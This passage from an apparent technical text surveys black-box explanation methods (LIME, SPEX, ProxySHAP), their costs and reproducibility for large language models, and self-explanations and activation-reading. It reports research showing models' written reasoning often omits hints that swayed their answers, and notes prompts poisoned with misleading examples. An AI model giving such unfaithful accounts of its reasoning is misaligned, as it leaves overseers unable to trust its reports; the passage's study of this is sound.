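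Molnar and colleagues give a similar warning about significance tests. If someone tests 50 irrelevant columns at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks important is 92%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of columns. This removes most false alarms but makes the test miss more columns that matter.

### Fewer and larger units

Molnar and colleagues advise reducing the number of columns before explaining a model. One way is to train the model on fewer columns, for example by adding a column only if it improves the predictions, but this doesn't help someone who can only query a finished model. The other way is to group the columns and give each group one number.

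In the phone study, researchers grouped the measurements into categories such as app use, music and overall phone use, and found that app use and overall phone use together were mostly enough to predict conscientiousness. People can remember that finding, unlike a list of 1,821 separate importances. But it doesn't show whether heavy app use goes with more or less conscientiousness. Molnar and colleagues say that researchers have hardly begun to answer such questions for groups, and warn that a group is useless to readers if nobody can say what its members have in common.

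For photographs, LIME groups pixels into roughly 70 to 100 regions. The size of the regions affects the result, as Garreau and Mardaoui showed with a simple model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one region, LIME gives that region a coefficient of about 1. If the shape extends over $p$ regions, each gets only about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 1/8 for four regions and 1/512 for ten, because a region makes a difference only in the rare copies where all the others are left visible. With ten regions, the coefficients add up to about 0.02, even though blacking out any one region would change the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value would give each region 0.1.

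Large units avoid this problem but can hide opposing effects. If one sentence of a contract raises the probability of an answer by 30 points and another in the same paragraph lowers it by 30, the paragraph's attribution may be close to zero.

That is also the main risk of searching from coarse to fine. Suppose a contract has 60 paragraphs, each with five sentences of 20 words. A program could score the paragraphs, keep the best five, score their 25 sentences, keep the best five, and score their 100 words. It would estimate 185 numbers instead of 6,000. But in the first round it would drop the paragraph with the two opposing sentences, so it would never score those sentences.

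### Narrowing the text with a cheaper model

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarse-to-fine search to explain how language models answer questions about long documents. In the early rounds, it applies LIME to the answers of a smaller, cheaper model, first with paragraphs as units and then with sentences, and keeps the highest-scoring units until the remaining text is short enough. It then applies LIME to the target model, using altered copies that differ only in the selected passages, where each word has a 50% chance of being kept.

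Liu and colleagues tested the method on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, using two language models from 2024. They deleted the words with the highest attributions and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell.

| Model and documents | 10 words deleted | 50 words deleted | 100 words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, contracts | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
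| DeepSeek V3, contracts | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, papers | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3, papers | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Plain LIME, with 1,000 copies of the full document, scored zero throughout, as did an explanation of the small model alone, even with 10,000 copies. Liu and colleagues blame "attribution dilution", in which there are too few copies for the number of words, so the estimates cannot be distinguished from noise. But plain LIME is a weak baseline here, because one of their contracts has 6,000 words, and 1,000 copies cannot determine 6,000 coefficients. LIME with sentences as units would have been a stronger baseline.

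Comparing the full method with a version that lacks the small model is more informative. That version scored 0.21, 0.43 and 0.76 for GPT-4o on contracts, almost the same as the full method. Liu and colleagues say in one place that the large model does the narrowing in this version, and in another that there is no narrowing. Only the first description fits the results, since without narrowing the method would amount to plain LIME. If that description is right, the small model chose passages about as well as the large one.

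They also compared the method's word lists with passages that lawyers had highlighted as evidence. A list twice as long as the lawyers' passage contained 91% of the passage's words, and a list one and a half times as long contained 65%. Such lists would help someone who has to check the contract, but their overlap with the lawyers' passages doesn't establish fidelity, because the model may have relied on something else.

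In a third test, on film reviews averaging 228 words, Liu and colleagues fixed the least important words one at a time and compared fidelity at the best stage with fidelity at the start. It was 11% higher on average. Some of that gain was guaranteed, because the best of many stages can hardly be worse than the first.

Words outside the selected passages get no attribution. If the large model relies on a clause that the small one ignored, the explanation will omit it, and the reader can't tell. The narrowing step also uses random copies, so another run could select different paragraphs. Liu and colleagues measured fidelity but not agreement between runs.

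### Searching for the few combinations that matter

Grouping and narrowing both reduce the number of units, but Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, keep all the units and assume that only a few combinations matter. Their method is model-agnostic and handles about 1,000 units. Earlier methods for explaining interactions handled about 20 because they listed every possible combination.

SPEX describes a model's outputs by a Fourier expansion, which for the spam email from earlier is short enough to write out. Let $s_A$ be +1 if sentence A is present and −1 if it is absent, and likewise for B and C. The filter's eight outputs then follow the formula

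$$v = 0.35 + 0.2\,s_A + 0.1\,s_B + 0.05\,s_C + 0.1\,s_A s_B.$$

Three sentences allow eight terms, but the terms for A with C, B with C, and all three together are zero. An expansion with few non-negligible terms is called sparse. Once the terms are known, other explanations can be calculated from them. For instance, a unit's Shapley value is found by taking each term that contains the unit and has an odd number of units, dividing the term by that number, adding the results, and doubling the total. For the email, this gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, as before.

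With 1,000 words there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible terms. SPEX looks for the large ones in four steps.

1. **Choosing the masks.** SPEX sets up eight imaginary switches and connects each word to a random selection of them. A word stays in the text if an odd number of its switches are on, and otherwise a placeholder replaces it. The eight switches have 256 settings, so this gives 256 altered texts.

2. **Separating the terms.** From the model's 256 outputs, SPEX calculates 256 sums, each made up of terms that these texts cannot tell apart. In reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, it found about 86 large terms on average. If 86 terms fall into 256 sums at random, each has a 72% chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX uses three different sets of connections, so only about 2% of the terms would share a sum every time.

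3. **Identifying each term.** SPEX repeats the queries with a chosen set of words flipped, so that present words become absent and absent words present. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of flipped words. For 1,000 words SPEX uses 55 such sets, which gives every term a pattern of 55 signs. The sets come from a BCH code, a tool that engineers use to correct errors in digital messages. Small terms in the same sum can reverse some of the signs, much as noise on a line corrupts a message. The basic decoder still identifies the words if their number plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

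4. **Subtracting and repeating.** SPEX subtracts each term it has identified from every sum that contains it. This can leave another large term alone in its sum, so the decoder tries again until it finds nothing new.

A 1,000-word text takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries, counting those for the unflipped texts. This is only about a third more than the 31,488 queries needed for a 100-word text.

Kang and colleagues tested how well each method could predict a model's output when about half of the text, chosen at random, was missing. The table gives their results for a small language model that rates film reviews. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

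| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

They summarise the gain over single-unit attributions on large inputs as "up to 20%", which matches the gain on the longest reviews. But across their three datasets, the gain for texts with at least 64 units ranged from about 9% to 70%.

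SHAP's negative scores look worse than they are, because Shapley values are not meant to predict the output for a text with half its words missing. The test is also somewhat unfair to LIME, which gives more weight to copies close to the original. SPEX got worse as reviews grew longer, and the number of terms it found fell from 118 to 82, so it may have missed some.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the word "trolley", which occurs twice. SPEX found that the two occurrences combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle.

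For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative values to many words in the last sentence, which mentions not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. Few people would have expected the sentence to lower accuracy, because it gives another reason not to pull the lever.

### When the assumption fails

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the expansion is not sparse. Each sum then contains several sizeable terms, and the decoder finds nothing or identifies the wrong words.

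A model can follow a simple rule and still have an expansion that is far from sparse. Suppose a filter flags an email only if it contains all of 20 particular words. Its expansion has 2²⁰ terms, all equally tiny, so none stands out. Random masks would also keep all 20 words only about once in a million queries, so the filter would appear to flag nothing.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which few interactions matter. One is that the model doesn't rely on very large combinations of words, as this filter does. Another is that the model's average response doesn't fall too sharply as words are removed. The paper found sparse interactions in twelve pairings of language models with datasets, though none of the models was large by current standards. It also counts interactions differently from SPEX, treating each one as a group of words that must all be present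 or a group in which any one word is enough. By that count the 20-word rule is a single interaction, so the result supports SPEX's assumption only indirectly.

### Successors to SPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of queries to about a tenth by also assuming that if three words matter in combination, the pairs among them are likely to matter too. When they removed one word at a time from the largest interactions in two tasks, more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations were also among the largest. Molnar and colleagues relay similar advice for tables, suggesting that a three-way interaction be considered only if all its pairs are significant.

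Boosted trees are good at learning such nested patterns. ProxySPEX therefore trains them to predict the model's output from the list of words present, then extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this works less well when the large interactions are few but not nested.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also train trees to imitate the model, but they calculate the trees' interactions exactly with an extended form of TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP needs access to a model's internals. Here it uses the trees' internals, so the method only has to query the original model. Their method, ProxySHAP, works with more than 1,000 units and had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets.

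The trees never imitate the model perfectly, but ProxySHAP can use the same queries to estimate and correct their errors. This correction reliably improves attributions for single units. For interactions among $k$ units, however, the upper bound on its sampling variance grows like $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of units, and on large inputs the correction can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units, or when the number of queries is far above $n^{k-1}$. For triples among 1,000 units, that means far more than a million queries. Without the correction, the estimate may never reach the exact value, however many queries are used.

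The accuracy figures for large inputs also need some caution. Beyond 25 units, Thies and colleagues could not calculate exact interactions for most models. For wide tables, they compared against tree-based models, which are easier for ProxySHAP's trees to imitate. They acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP kept its lead on other kinds of model.

These methods still leave readers with a long list. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to keep the fidelity of the full set, and they acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single attributions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also questions the evidence that SPEX's results match human reasoning, because the annotators had marked relevant passages without saying how those passages combine.

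*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) goes back to giving each unit one number. Only terms with an odd number of units affect Shapley values, so the method uses boosted trees to find the large ones and fits a regression using only those. This makes the attributions more accurate, but an input with 1,000 words still gets 1,000 attributions.

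## What changes when the model is a large language model?

An attribution divides up a number, and Sarpong and Commey define it for a model that returns a single real value, such as the loan model's 31%. A large language model returns text, so someone first has to turn it into a number, and the choice of number affects the explanation.

### What counts as the output

Suppose a bank gives a language model an applicant's file and asks for a decision. The model outputs, "Refuse. Debts are high, and the applicant moved recently." It generates this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token at each step.

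The simplest choice is to explain the probability that the reply starts with "Refuse". Each altered version of the file then produces one number, as with the spam email. If deleting the line about the move leaves this probability unchanged, the line gets a score of zero, even though the reply mentions the move.

Another option is to explain the whole reply. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, used a small language model to score how similar in meaning each new answer was to the original. By this measure the line about the move would matter, because deleting it changes the reply. But the attributions also depend on the scoring model. If that model rates two letters as nearly identical because they differ only in "refuse" and "approve", the explanation will not show what drove the decision.

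A developer looking for the cause of a model's mistakes may prefer to explain whether each answer is correct, scoring it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. This requires knowing the right answer, and it treats all wrong answers alike.

The first option is often unavailable because most interfaces don't return probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) that responded, only 164, or 23%, returned probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Without probabilities, an auditor can ask the same question many times with random sampling turned on and count the refusals. A hundred answers estimate the probability of refusal with a typical error of up to 5 percentage points, so 2,000 altered files would require 200,000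 answers.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the file influences the decision partly through that reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that the usual attribution methods lose this influence. Suppose the model writes "Debts are high relative to income" and then "Refuse". An attribution for "Refuse" might give 0.7 to the sentence about debts and 0.3 to the line in the file about the move. The usual methods discard the 0.7 that belongs to the model's own text, so the explanation names only the move.

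Walker and Ewetz divide the 0.7 among the parts of the file that led to the sentence. If the line about debts accounts for 60% of it and the line about income for 40%, then debts get 0.42, income gets 0.28, and the move stays at 0.30. On four open models with three to eight billion parameters, this improved existing methods by up to 40% on average. However, the calculation sets negative influences to zero, so a line that counted in the applicant's favour disappears from the explanation. It also requires the text of the reasoning, which providers of closed models often hide.

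### What one explanation costs

A long contract can fill a prompt of 50,000 tokens, or roughly 37,000 words. Explaining one answer with 2,000 altered copies of that prompt takes 100 million input tokens. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, at 8 dollars per million input tokens. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 10 dollars and charges 2 dollars for the smaller GPT-6 Sol.

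| Model | Dollars per million input tokens | Dollars for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 1,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 200 |

One-word answers add only a few cents. But if Fable 5.2 writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, that adds another 400 dollars, at 40 dollars per million output tokens. Doing five runs to report a range would bring the input cost alone to 4,000 dollars. Deleting units instead of replacing them with a placeholder shortens the copies, which halves the input cost if half the text is missing on average.

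Caching can reduce the cost much further when the altered units are all near the end of the prompt. Providers store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and charge less if the next prompt begins the same way. For Fable 5.2, reading stored tokens costs 0.20 dollars per million. If the auditor only wants to explain the influence of the last 2,000 tokens, the other 48,000 are the same in every copy. The 2,000 copies then cost about 19 dollars for the stored tokens and 32 dollars for the rest, plus a small charge for storage. But if the altered units are spread throughout the contract, most copies differ near the start, and caching saves little.

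Prices are also falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 800-dollar explanation would cost about 62 dollars after one year and less than 5 dollars after two. But the rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

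This helps less with the newest models, because the estimate keeps the score fixed while the model changes. A cheaper model may match Fable 5.2's scores next year, but explaining that model's decisions would not explain Fable 5.2's. The price of the best available model falls much more slowly, if at all. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, while GPT-6 Astra costs four times as much per input token as GPT-4o, the most expensive model in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Some of the 13-fold fall may also come from models that solve problems with fewer reasoning tokens, which would not reduce the number of tokens in a contract.

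An organisation that can accept a slightly older model can spend less by running an open model on its own hardware, paying for electricity and computing time instead of tokens. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Liu and colleagues proposed explaining an expensive model by running LIME or KernelSHAP on a cheap one. They reasoned that language models often respond similarly to similar inputs, and they use two tests to check whether a particular cheap model is a good enough proxy.

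The first test covers a whole task, such as judging film reviews. For up to 50 inputs, it compares the proxy's explanation with one made directly from the expensive model, measuring how well each predicts the expensive model's responses to altered copies of the input. The proxy passes if its explanations have, on average, at least 90% of the fidelity of the direct ones, with 99% confidence. The second test checks whether the two models give the same answer on each new input. If they disagree, the program explains the expensive model directly.

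In experiments with 12 models, when the first test approved a proxy, it was right 98.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that using proxies cut costs by 88.2%, but the saving depended on the task. With the proxies running on local hardware, explanations for GPT-4o cost about a fourteenth as much as without proxies for film reviews, and about a sixth as much for school and university exam questions.

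Whether the result still explains the expensive model is less clear. The second test is weak by itself, because the two small credit models that both gave the refused applicant 31% would pass it, even though one relied mainly on income and the other on the debt-to-income ratio. The first test is stronger because it uses the expensive model's own outputs, but it only checks the average, so a proxy can pass and still explain one particular refusal badly. Fidelity here is also the share of altered copies for which the explanation predicts the right answer, so two explanations can rank the reasons differently and still predict the same answers.

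A proxy may therefore be good enough for a developer but not for a refused applicant, who can demand the principles "actually applied". Liu and colleagues tested two uses for developers. In one, they shortened GPT-4o's prompts by removing the least important worked examples while keeping at least 90% of its performance. For chemistry questions, they could remove 41% of the examples using proxy explanations, 49% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 29% by random deletion. In the other, they removed examples that an attacker had planted to mislead GPT-4o, and its accuracy on film reviews recovered to 94.0% with proxy explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own.

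Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cheap and expensive models may be less alike on hard reasoning problems. People pay for expensive models to solve those problems, so the program would have to fall back on direct explanation where it costs the most. To check a single proxy explanation, an auditor could run 50 altered copies of the input through the expensive model and see how well the explanation predicts its answers. For the 50,000-token contract, this would cost about 20 dollars on Fable 5.2.

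### The same prompt, a different answer

So far, randomness came from the explanation method, so fixing the seed or evaluating every coalition removed it. A language model may return different outputs for the same query, so these steps may not be enough.

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

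The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and adding 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

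A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the program divides up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is the main reason the order varies. Many people had assumed the cause was that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times. The same batch gives the same results every time, but a customer can't control how many other people are using the server. When the company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the modified server took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

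vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open programs for running language models, now have deterministic modes based on this idea. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Vosti* that these modes don't always work. They compared the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities, and counted any difference, however small, as a failure. Three of the four configurations they tested passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind with Gemma 3 4B. For example, one vLLM configuration gave identical scores in only 193 of 296 comparisons between different batches. Many of these differences would not change any words in the answer. They also built a server, with a formal proof of its design, that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models.

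The answers themselves also differ sometimes, though less often. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a standard SGLang server, and 33 of 1,319 answers to school maths problems changed.

Deterministic output used to slow servers considerably, but the slowdown has since become much smaller. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the modified calculations can reduce the amount of text a server produces by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the speed of the whole batch by more than half, including for customers who had not asked for it. Xin and colleagues' server took only 4–17% longer per token than a standard one, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. But someone who uses a model through a paid interface can't install such a server and depends on the provider to offer one.

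In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times, alongside other prompts that varied between runs, and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by 5 points or more. The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the ten tokens had probabilities near zero, where there is little room to vary, and probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more.

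The reason is the way models turn raw scores into probabilities. If rounding changes a token's score by a small amount $\Delta z$, its probability $p$ changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z.$$

A change of 0.1 in the score moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 points but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points. This affects explanations because a model that is certain about the complete file may be quite uncertain about a copy with half the lines missing.

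When an attribution averages many outputs, most of this noise cancels out. If every probability has an independent error of about 1 point, and a unit's attribution averages 1,000 differences between pairs of outputs, the attribution's error is about 0.04 points. That is probably less than the error from sampling coalitions, but it can still reverse the order of units with nearly equal attributions. A fixed seed still selects the same altered copies, but it no longer guarantees the same explanation, because the model may respond to those copies differently.

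A direct question does not average out random variation in the model's answers. If an auditor lowers the applicant's debts from 30,000 to 28,000 euros and the probability of refusal falls by one percentage point, the fall may be noise. The auditor would have to repeat both queries several times to find out.

Explanations of whole answers are more vulnerable to variation between runs, because one different token can change everything the model writes after it. The similarity score can then fall even when the prompt is unchanged. Anyone using such a score should first run the original prompt several times to measure how much the score varies by itself. An attribution smaller than that variation can't be distinguished from chance without many repetitions.

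The provider may also change the model without saying so. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints by sending each one the letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Even OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave slightly different probabilities each time, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the average. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to stay the same, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

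If this year's explanation differs from last year's, an auditor using a paid interface therefore has to consider an unannounced change to the model, as well as the explanation method and any update the provider announced. Hourly monitoring would have cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so the auditor could record the same kind of signal alongside every explanation. If the auditor also stored all the altered prompts and the model's answers, others could recalculate the explanation exactly. This would let them check the calculation, but not whether the model would give the same answers again.

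### Explanations the model writes about itself

The bank could also ask the language model why it refused the applicant. For the 50,000-token prompt, this takes one extra query to Fable 5.2, and the input costs about 40 cents instead of 800 dollars. The answer comes in ordinary sentences, and the reader can ask for a simpler version. Asking also works with any chat model, without access to probabilities or internal numbers.

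A long free-form explanation is unlikely to be worded the same way twice, because rounding differences have many chances to change a token. One model gave 80 different answers about Feynman even at temperature zero. Two versions of an explanation may give the same reasons in different words, so an auditor would have to compare their content.

The larger problem is fidelity. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which showed that the hint had influenced it, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

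The test used models from early 2025 and examined reasoning written before the answer. An explanation written afterwards may be even less reliable, since the model can read its own answer and produce a plausible justification for it. For example, a bank's model could cite high debts because they are a common reason for refusing a loan, whether or not they affected its decision.

However, models can sometimes report accurately on their own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats or loans, using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. The models had not been told these weights and could not have guessed them from common sense. Yet when asked how much each attribute mattered, their answers tracked the weights behind their choices. Further training made their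 reports more accurate, including for choices the training had not covered.

A model's explanation of its own decision is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test. If the stated reason for refusing an applicant is debt, the bank can lower the debts in the file and run the model again. The test costs a few dollars, even with several repetitions to allow for noise.

### Reading the model's activations

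A researcher with access to a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt, can compare the model's explanation of its answer with how it computed that answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

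Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language or the city of Paris. A trained autoencoder gives the same features for the same activations every time, so it is reproducible in the narrow sense. But its training starts from random numbers, so another run may produce a different set of features for the same language model.

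In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose measured how reproducible an autoencoder's features are. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Two laboratories could therefore explain the same answer from the same model with largely different features, and both explanations could be correct.

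The result depends on the type of autoencoder and the measure of agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should treat feature consistency as a goal in its own right. With suitable design choices, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs, where 1 would mean that the runs had learned the same features. Such an average can be high even if many features have no close match, so the 0.80 doesn't contradict the 30%.

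Circuit tracing, the method behind the addition example, maps how features influence each other and the output. It uses learned features similar to an autoencoder's, so a different seed would probably change the map too. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, researchers had to group related features by hand to make the maps readable, and two people might group them differently.

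The most readable approach is to have a language model describe the activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. These oracles could recover information that a model had learned in training but that did not appear in the prompt, which attributing the output to parts of the prompt could not show. But the description is generated text, so it can be fluent and wrong, and an oracle trained with another seed may describe the same activations differently.

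All of these methods require the model's activations, so a bank that pays for access to a closed model would have to rely on the provider to run them.
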